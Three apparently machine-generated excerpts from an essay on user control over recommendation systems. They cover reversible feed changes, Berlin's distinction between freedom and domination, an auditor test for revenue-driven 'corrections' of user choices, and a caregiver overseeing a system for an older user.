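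Easy reversal is compatible with limits like Ana's, which she wanted to be hard to lift, as long as she chose the difficulty herself. One tap should undo anything the company has arranged. Lifting her own limit should take as long as she decided in advance, and the company shouldn't add a delay of its own.

Being able to reverse changes isn't enough, because Berlin separates the question of how much control people face from the question of who controls them. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of freedom and still rule them. Similarly, a company might let Ana undo any change to her feed and still decide what she sees whenever she doesn't bother to undo one.

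An outside auditor could test whether the company's corrections are independent of its revenue. Each time the system infers that a user really wants something other than what she picked, the auditor would record whether the correction makes her watch for longer. Some corrections should keep Ana in the app, such as one that suggests a cookery series in Portuguese that she loves. But if nearly all corrections across millions of users increase viewing time, the company is probably selecting the desires that make it money.

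Ms. Bell can't use most of these safeguards herself, so somebody who knows her has to read the notes, question them and undo the mistakes. Claire is a much better choice than the company that runs the system, although she stands to inherit the heirlooms.
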